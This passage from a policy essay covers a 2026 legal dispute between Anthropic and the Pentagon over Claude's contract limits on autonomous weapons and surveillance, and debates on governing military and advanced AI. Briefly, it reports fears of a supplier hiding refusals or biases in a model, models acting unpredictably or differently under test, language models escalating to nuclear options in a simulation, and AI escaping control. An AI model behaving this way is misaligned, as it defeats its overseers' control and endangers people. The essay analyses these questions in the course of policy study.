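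Limits on legal competence explain why EU law, the Council of Europe's treaty and American state laws leave out weapons. They do not explain the differences in how civilian risks are regulated, because the same legislatures had the power to regulate them. Nor do they explain inaction by national parliaments. Belgium's parliament has full authority over the Belgian army, but its 2018 call for a ban on killer robots was a non-binding resolution.

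Competence therefore best explains the missing rules on weapons outside national capitals, and visible victims with weak opponents best explain the civilian rules. A table of eight rows cannot prove either explanation. If the four explanations' predictions of "rules" or "no rules" were all coin tosses, any given explanation would have a 9 in 256 (3.5 per cent) chance of being right for at least seven of the eight risks, and there would be about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of the four would be that accurate. The real risk of being misled is greater, because the explanations overlap and whoever fills in the table already knows which risks have rules.

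## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Almost no AI law covers armed forces, so a supplier's contract terms were among the few limits on how the American military could use advanced AI in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two such limits in its terms, one on autonomous weapons and one on surveillance. When it refused to remove them, the government tried to bar it from all federal work.

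### The two limits and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers, which allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Nothing in the software enforced these limits. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or shut the model down once it was installed.

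The weapons limit was worded narrowly and did not cover software that suggests targets to a person. The United States reportedly relied on such software in its strikes on Iran.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war, ordered that a similar clause be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

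Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Hegseth then met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

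Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days. Officials usually reserve this label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

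Negotiations continued even so. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A 2010 provision on Pentagon purchases | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
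| Early ruling | 26 March: temporarily blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | Officials had punished the company for its criticism | The Pentagon had reasonable grounds for distrust |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification for the three measures was a four-page memorandum dated after two of them. The government had since largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access installed models through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic, and Lin held that the company's criticism in the press was not a lawful reason to penalise it.

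The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

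At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had cited much the same unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Neither case will decide whether autonomous weapons need limits. Lin noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy a model without restrictions.

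On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

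The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome to move its classified AI work off Anthropic. Its technology chief told Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that 90 per cent had been moved by September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move the rest by October.

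### The government's argument

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove the members of Congress who make the laws that bind American forces and the president who commands them, but they don't elect software suppliers. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, the armed forces would fight under rules that differed from one program to the next, and a company could change them whenever its management changed. People who like Anthropic's limits might hate those of a company with different politics.

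The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer under missile attack would not have time to call. Michael also warned that a supplier could hide biases in a model or change its behaviour during fighting. Suspicion alone could do harm, because a commander who doubts that a system will obey has to plan around it.

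These points are a better argument for changing suppliers than for a boycott. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, or that it could alter a model already in use. The government's case is stronger for future models, because the company that trains them decides what they learn, and outsiders may struggle to detect a hidden refusal. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and its memorandum did not explain why those tests would be inadequate.

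### The company's argument

Amodei's argument about weapons was narrower than that of campaigners in Geneva, who say a machine must never decide to kill. He said that Claude could not yet make that decision reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that Anthropic knew how its models fail because it had built and tested them. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when they work with little supervision. Anthropic could state these limits without taking over the military's command decisions.

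The argument about surveillance depends less on reliability. Governments can already collect a great deal of information about citizens, and AI could let them analyse far more of it than human staff could. Anthropic told the Pentagon that this changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Where the law does not address these uses, a promise to act lawfully protects people very little. The same objection applies to autonomous weapons, since no treaty prohibits them and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits them.

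Amodei also denied wanting a veto and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael had complained that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

If Claude became more accurate than a human operator, the reliability argument would no longer hold, and Anthropic would have to find another reason for the limit or give it up. Similarly, most participants in the drone experiment accepted the autonomous drone once it was safer. Anthropic also judges its own product. It markets itself as cautious, so its commercial interest and its principles aligned here, at least outside government.

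### Other companies, staff and the public

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires only appropriate human judgment, so the Pentagon decides what this limit means. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

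Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits, and a group of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic in the main round and one for the government, from AFPI. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, free speech groups and technology trade associations. Many of them had reasons to oppose the blacklisting that were unrelated to autonomous weapons, such as concern for free speech or contractors' rights.

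Evidence of wider public opinion is mostly indirect. Few voters knew about the contract terms before February, so pollsters had no earlier answers for comparison. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues dates from January 2026, before the public break in late February, so it does not measure reactions to the break. Anthropic had refused to allow the use that respondents accepted least, but people could support that refusal without opposing military AI in general.

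### What Congress did

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in the following months. Arms Control Today lists proposals by Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, and one by Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June was the most successful. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, finished a draft of the annual defence bill that included most of the Coons-Reed bill's language and substantial parts of Kelly's. Kelly's provision aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

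The committee's text would write the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, spell out much of what that standard requires. People would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to test weapons under realistic conditions and keep a database of failures and near misses. The text would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

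The same text endorses autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to put strong safeguards in the final law. The dispute had drawn legislators' attention and led to a detailed draft, but not to a binding rule.

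### Whether concern spread beyond weapons

Anthropic presented its limits on weapons and surveillance together from the start, so the presence of surveillance in the debate is not evidence of spillover. The later outcome for each limit is more informative. The weapons limit did better in the Senate committee, and the adopted text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Privacy advocates were paying attention, as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology joined the litigation, but legislators gave them less.

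Testing and incident reporting show more sign of spillover. The committee's rules cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and the proposed database resembles California's requirement that large AI developers report safety incidents. However, the rules Arms Control Today describes apply to the Pentagon and place no duties on AI companies. The committee could also have taken much of the testing language from the Pentagon's 2023 directive even if the dispute had never happened.

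The effect on limits that companies set themselves may even be negative. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It argues that the ruling leaves other American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The dispute may discourage developers from refusing government uses for which they think their models are unsafe, though less so if the full court reverses the ruling.

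There is little sign that the fight drew officials away from other dangers of advanced AI. In April, a few weeks after the ban, Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defence against cyberattacks. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it while the dispute over weapons continued. Lin took this cooperation as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

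### How far one case can go

The dispute shows that a private limit on autonomous weapons can fail without anyone winning an argument about the weapons. The Pentagon replaced the supplier, so the supplier's limit no longer applied. A statute would have bound the Pentagon and every supplier.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about public dread, because it began in private contract talks and Amodei's stated reasons were reliability and civil rights. Voters learned of it only after both sides had taken their positions. Fear of killer robots probably made the story easier to report and Anthropic's refusal easier to defend, but nobody has measured either effect.

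The case also cannot show what caused the bills. Reports of civilian deaths in Iran might have moved the same senators to act, and the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons dates back to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. Trump's hostility to Anthropic also turned a contract disagreement into a partisan fight, which may have encouraged Democrats to write bills and made Republicans more reluctant to support them openly.

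People know about this dispute because the negotiations collapsed in public. Other suppliers may have quietly won limits or dropped them without complaint. The terms of their classified contracts would show how unusual Anthropic's experience was.

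## Arguments over whether this fear helps govern advanced AI

Writers on catastrophic AI risk have argued since at least 2020 about whether fear of autonomous weapons makes advanced AI easier or harder to govern. Some think rules on the weapons would be good practice for the harder problem of governing advanced AI. Others think the campaign for those rules uses up effort and credibility needed for the harder problem. A third view is that worries about different AI risks mostly reinforce one another.

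### A first exercise in international AI rules

Aguirre (2020) makes the most developed case for regulating autonomous weapons as practice for governing advanced AI in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots* three years earlier.

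Aguirre argued that limits on advanced AI will require rival military powers to cooperate, and that the institutions for this will take time to build. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems on a smaller scale. Countries feel pressure to race, they work in secret, and they may field systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Both technologies are dangerous at first because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. A treaty on autonomous weapons would set a precedent for avoiding a race and set at least one agreed limit on the decisions that people may hand to machines. Aguirre doubted that civilian institutions could provide practice in this kind of cooperation, because they leave out military questions to make agreement easier.

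Later events confirmed his point about civilian institutions, since both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude defence. Two of his other premises now look weaker. He wrote that few if any arms makers were profiting from the kinds of weapon a treaty might prohibit, and that such weapons had very little public support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that arms makers were increasingly investing in AI and partnering with AI companies. In the 2026 nine-country survey, average support for a fully autonomous system was below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. One reader had warned in the comments on Aguirre's post that the weapons would become harder to regulate as they became more useful in battle.

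Aguirre thought autonomous weapons gave military powers their easiest chance to coordinate successfully. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that chance was lost at the Geneva conference in November. Supporters began the week by proposing a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon the text had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could define, and it later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

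Autonomous weapons may not have been an easier case for a treaty than advanced AI, though if they were, a treaty on advanced AI looks a long way off. An autonomous weapon mainly endangers the enemy, so an army loses something by giving it up. A highly capable AI that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, so any government that believes in the risk has a selfish reason to want limits. Aguirre's comparison depends on the two races being alike, but they differ in this respect.

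### What fear can show

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, defend the fear. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979. Jonas thought modern technology could do irreversible harm in a future nobody has experienced, so the past is a poor guide to it. He also thought people recognise an evil more easily than a good. In his view, if they imagine the worst a technology could do and notice what they would be horrified to lose, they learn what they have a duty to protect. He thought this method takes effort, because people don't fear for distant generations unprompted.

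Using fear to learn what people value works fairly well for autonomous weapons. Dread of a machine choosing whom to kill shows that people want a human to make that decision and answer for it. Kritski and Almeida expect such concerns to create the political conditions for new oversight, as they believe fear did with earlier weapons.

Kritski and Almeida's historical evidence is mixed. Public fear of nuclear fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban. Their other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Aguirre also prefers to the landmine treaty as a model. They attribute the convention to pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations, which is not the same as public fear. The United States had already given up its offensive biological programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for biological weapons when it had nuclear ones. The convention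 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly kept building biological weapons after joining it.

Jonas's argument also applies less directly to advanced AI than it seems to. People already find killer robots frightening and easy to imagine, so by his reasoning they need to cultivate a fear of AI catastrophe, which most find hard to picture. The two fears also differ in what they seek to protect, since a drone that hunts people threatens the principle that somebody must answer for a killing, while an AI catastrophe threatens humanity's survival, which was Jonas's main concern.

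Jonas wanted gloomy forecasts to count for more than hopeful ones, which invites people to neglect probability in the way Sunstein describes. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a rule that accounts for probability: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight, which he suggests as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. The rule considers how bad the worst case is, however vivid it seems, so advanced AI would come before any weapon that cannot kill everyone.

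### What could carry over

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, draws three lessons from comparing military AI with nuclear weapons. He argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them, and that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. He also argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", so assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined that term for disasters in complex systems, where small faults combine in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in.

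Human control seems to be the easiest idea from the weapons debate to reuse for advanced AI. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems includes the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which applies as well to a company whose AI agent does damage as to an army. The draft's practical measures apply much less well. A commander can confine a drone to one valley, two hours and five targets, but a developer cannot set such limits on a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different tasks.

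A standard vague enough for every government to accept may reassure people without protecting them. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey understands the September 2026 text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission limits that a person approved beforehand. By the same logic, a developer who gave an AI agent a goal could claim that the agent was still under human control days later.

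The Geneva talks offer little on verification. Under their 2025 draft, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, with no outside inspectors. Nuclear arms control went much further. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do not yet have methods that all experts accept as conclusive.

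Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to verify their location and whether they are being used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds its strongest precedents in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors. Neither proposal depends on an agreement about autonomous weapons. A drone can recognise a target with a cheap chip, so counting specialised chips would not detect it, and inspecting drones would not prepare inspectors for data centres.

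Fujimoto and Benz also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison listed in 2023. Private companies lead the development of AI, it is digital, and it advances faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second difference applies better to drone software than to the most capable models, because training those models requires a very large, conspicuous building.

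Habits formed in negotiating over autonomous weapons could carry over to advanced AI if rivals learned to tell each other about accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Rules for advanced AI would need similar channels. But most of the diplomats and military lawyers who meet in Geneva are not the people who would negotiate over advanced AI. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and Kritski and Almeida do not trace those talks to Geneva. Habits of negotiation also lapse. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

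### How the fear could do harm

Critics of the killer robot image worry that it makes serious warnings sound like films. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, write that weapons completely beyond human control are still largely "a conceptual possibility". The term "autonomous weapons" is loose enough to cover drones, robot soldiers and computer viruses, and people fill the gaps in its meaning with fiction and speculation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and that attention to this familiar plot distracts people from three ways AI could already make war between humans more likely: arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

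The premise that dramatic images lead people to dismiss other warnings is weak. The phrase "killer robots" did not change opinion in Carpenter and Young's experiment, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about an AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Officials may react differently because they have professional reasons to avoid looking foolish, but no published experiment seems to have tested them.

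Fear could also turn AI into a matter for defence ministries, which would try to win a race instead of agreeing on limits. Some survey evidence supports this concern. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, and Americans became more willing to develop AI weapons when a pollster told them to suppose that another country was developing them. Although Kritski and Almeida defend fear, they warn that describing AI as a race may increase the risks that both the US and Chinese governments want to avoid.

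The claim that dread of autonomous weapons produced the race lacks evidence. Rivalry over advanced AI has other sources, including money. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. That idea comes from nuclear strategy and concerns superintelligence, so it would probably exist even if the public had never heard of autonomous weapons. Military interest can also help governance as well as hinder it, because the plan to verify the use of chips relies on export controls that the United States imposed on China largely for military reasons.

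Critics object that campaigners are spending political effort on a treaty that major powers reject, and they start from a sound premise. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that governments weigh a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness, then consider whether limits are feasible. In conference slides, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues note that the weapons governments ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They consider autonomous weapons neither inherently inhumane nor inherently ineffective, and "too useful to get ban buy-in", so they recommend limiting how the weapons are used and how autonomous they are.

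The conduct of the American and Russian delegations fits this analysis. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Tan's summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

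It is much less clear that the effort spent on autonomous weapons would otherwise have gone to advanced AI. The Geneva talks took time mostly from other disarmament work. A trade-off is more likely at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both subjects and whose co-founder Max Tegmark was still responding to the Geneva result in November. Some researchers complain of crowding out in the other direction. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weapons have received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about the future.

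Critics are also right that rules aimed at robots don't cover general-purpose models or software that suggests targets. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the military talks as the first effort at global AI regulation and attributes their slow progress largely to arguments over definitions. But nobody knows whether governments would have regulated the other systems if campaigners had focused on those instead. The best evidence that they might have is Rosert's study of napalm and cluster munitions, though it concerns arms talks in the 1970s.

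### Writers on catastrophic risk who are not persuaded

Several readers of Aguirre's post shared his worry about advanced AI but doubted that weapons deserved priority. Part of the disagreement is about whether the weapons could themselves cause a catastrophe. Aguirre thought that autonomous systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, and so make nuclear war more likely. He compared that danger with the soldiers' lives that machines might save. In simplified form:

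net deaths = *r* × *p* × *N* − *S*

Here *p* is the chance of a nuclear war in the next few decades, *N* is the number of people it would kill, *r* is the proportion by which autonomous weapons raise *p*, and *S* is the number of lives saved in other wars. Aguirre put *p* at 0.5 to 20 per cent, *N* at 1 to 7 billion and *r* at 10 per cent, which makes the first term between 0.5 million and 140 million deaths.

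A critic in the comments estimated *S*, the number of lives saved, at about 650,000 over 30 years. This assumed that automation would cut deaths in wars involving states, then about 87,000 a year, by a quarter. The critic suggested middling values of 10 per cent for *p*, the chance of nuclear war, and 4 billion for *N*, the number of people it would kill. With these figures, the weapons would cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the risk of nuclear war by more than about 0.16 per cent of its present level (650,000 ÷ 400 million). With Aguirre's lowest figures, the threshold is 13 per cent. The critic came to accept that escalation to nuclear war mattered more than some of the direct effects, but thought a 10 per cent rise in risk was too pessimistic. The result depends almost entirely on the size of this rise, *r*, and neither of them had data on it.

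Drone swarms seem unlikely to threaten humanity without a nuclear war. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk: general AI falls behind narrower AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag, and armed forces come to want swarms that can kill civilians. General-purpose AI has since advanced very quickly, and the attack drones in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars, so the first two conditions do not hold.

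Aguirre's critic also thought a ban would set the wrong precedent, because people who worry about advanced AI want to develop it safely, not prohibit it. That is no longer true of everyone in the field, since the proposed agreement on superintelligence would stop its premature creation. The critic seems to have been more accurate in expecting governments to agree more easily on civilian technology. EU countries have had common binding rules for the most capable models since 2025, though they did not have to agree on them with a military rival.

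Another objection is that the law itself may do harm. A comment on the copy of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* posted to the forum LessWrong accuses the Future of Life Institute of assuming that good legislation is available. The commenter believes that people have historically been far too eager to solve problems by regulation, and that the resulting damage has made humanity less able to deal with catastrophic risks. Nuclear power gives this some support, because some reactor rules raised costs for little gain in safety. The objection is weaker for weapons, because the rules would bind armies and leave civilian uses of the same technology alone.

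### Whether concerns about AI add to one another

Price rejects the assumption that caring about one AI risk means neglecting another. He argues that responsible regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that decisions made now will constrain later ones. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to address the risks together, because specialisation is inefficient.

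The complements view has gained ground since 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that talk of extinction was a distraction, has said publicly that he was wrong. He had worried that it would distract both individuals and the groups that lobby for policy, and he now thinks neither has happened. For example, he says, people concerned with bias and people concerned with catastrophe benefited from each other's efforts on President Biden's 2023 executive order.

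Narayanan's example concerns two civilian risks that the same officials handled in one document. But legislators who write AI laws usually leave defence to others. Because the two areas share few institutions, a rule on autonomous weapons has little chance of helping or hindering a rule on advanced AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi did not test fear of weapons, so they do not settle this either.

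Debates about autonomous weapons and advanced AI overlap where armies use general-purpose models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in a simulated world and could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated conflicts early, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The danger here comes from a general-purpose model's judgement rather than from a robot, so better tests of that judgement would help both armies and civilian developers. In this case, the view that work on autonomous weapons and work on advanced AI complement each other rests more on shared research than on shared fear.

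### What a treaty would ask of an AI company

Suppose states made the December 2025 draft from Geneva binding, and a company then trained an advanced general-purpose model. The table covers five uses of that model.

| What happens to the model | Is it part of an autonomous weapon under the draft? | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains it and sells it to businesses | No, because there is no weapon | Nothing |
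| An army uses it to summarise intelligence | No | Nothing |
| An army uses it to propose targets, and an officer approves each attack | No, because a person intervenes | Nothing |
| A contractor builds it into a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Help the state to review and test the weapon |
| The contractor installs a newer version in the same drone | Yes | Supply information for another review, if the change significantly affects targeting |

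Under the draft's definition, a model on a server is at most one component of an autonomous weapon. Even in the last two rows, the duties fall on the state, which would pass them on through its own laws or contracts.

Those terms could be demanding. Under the draft, the state should test the weapon in realistic simulations, reduce bias in its data and give operators an interface they can understand. The draft's limit on weapons that change their own mission also covers real-time machine learning, so the company would probably have to deliver a model that stops learning once it is in the field.

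On a strict reading, one clause in an earlier version of the draft might have kept large neural networks out of autonomous weapons altogether. It called on states to make the effects of these weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them, and nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network gives a particular answer. The clause was gone by December 2025, and in January Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. A stronger version appeared in the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC wanted to preserve, but it was removed in the closed session in September.

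The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people covers development as well as use, so a state that accepted it would presumably have to stop a company from adapting an AI model for a drone that recognises and attacks people. The company could still adapt the same model to recognise tanks, or to give an officer a list of people to attack.

The draft treaty would not require the company to check whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the model behaves well only during testing. It also would not require the company to protect the model from theft, report a dangerous capability or limit the computing power it uses for training. California and the EU already impose some of these duties. A company that sold nothing to armed forces or their contractors could comply with the treaty without changing anything it does.
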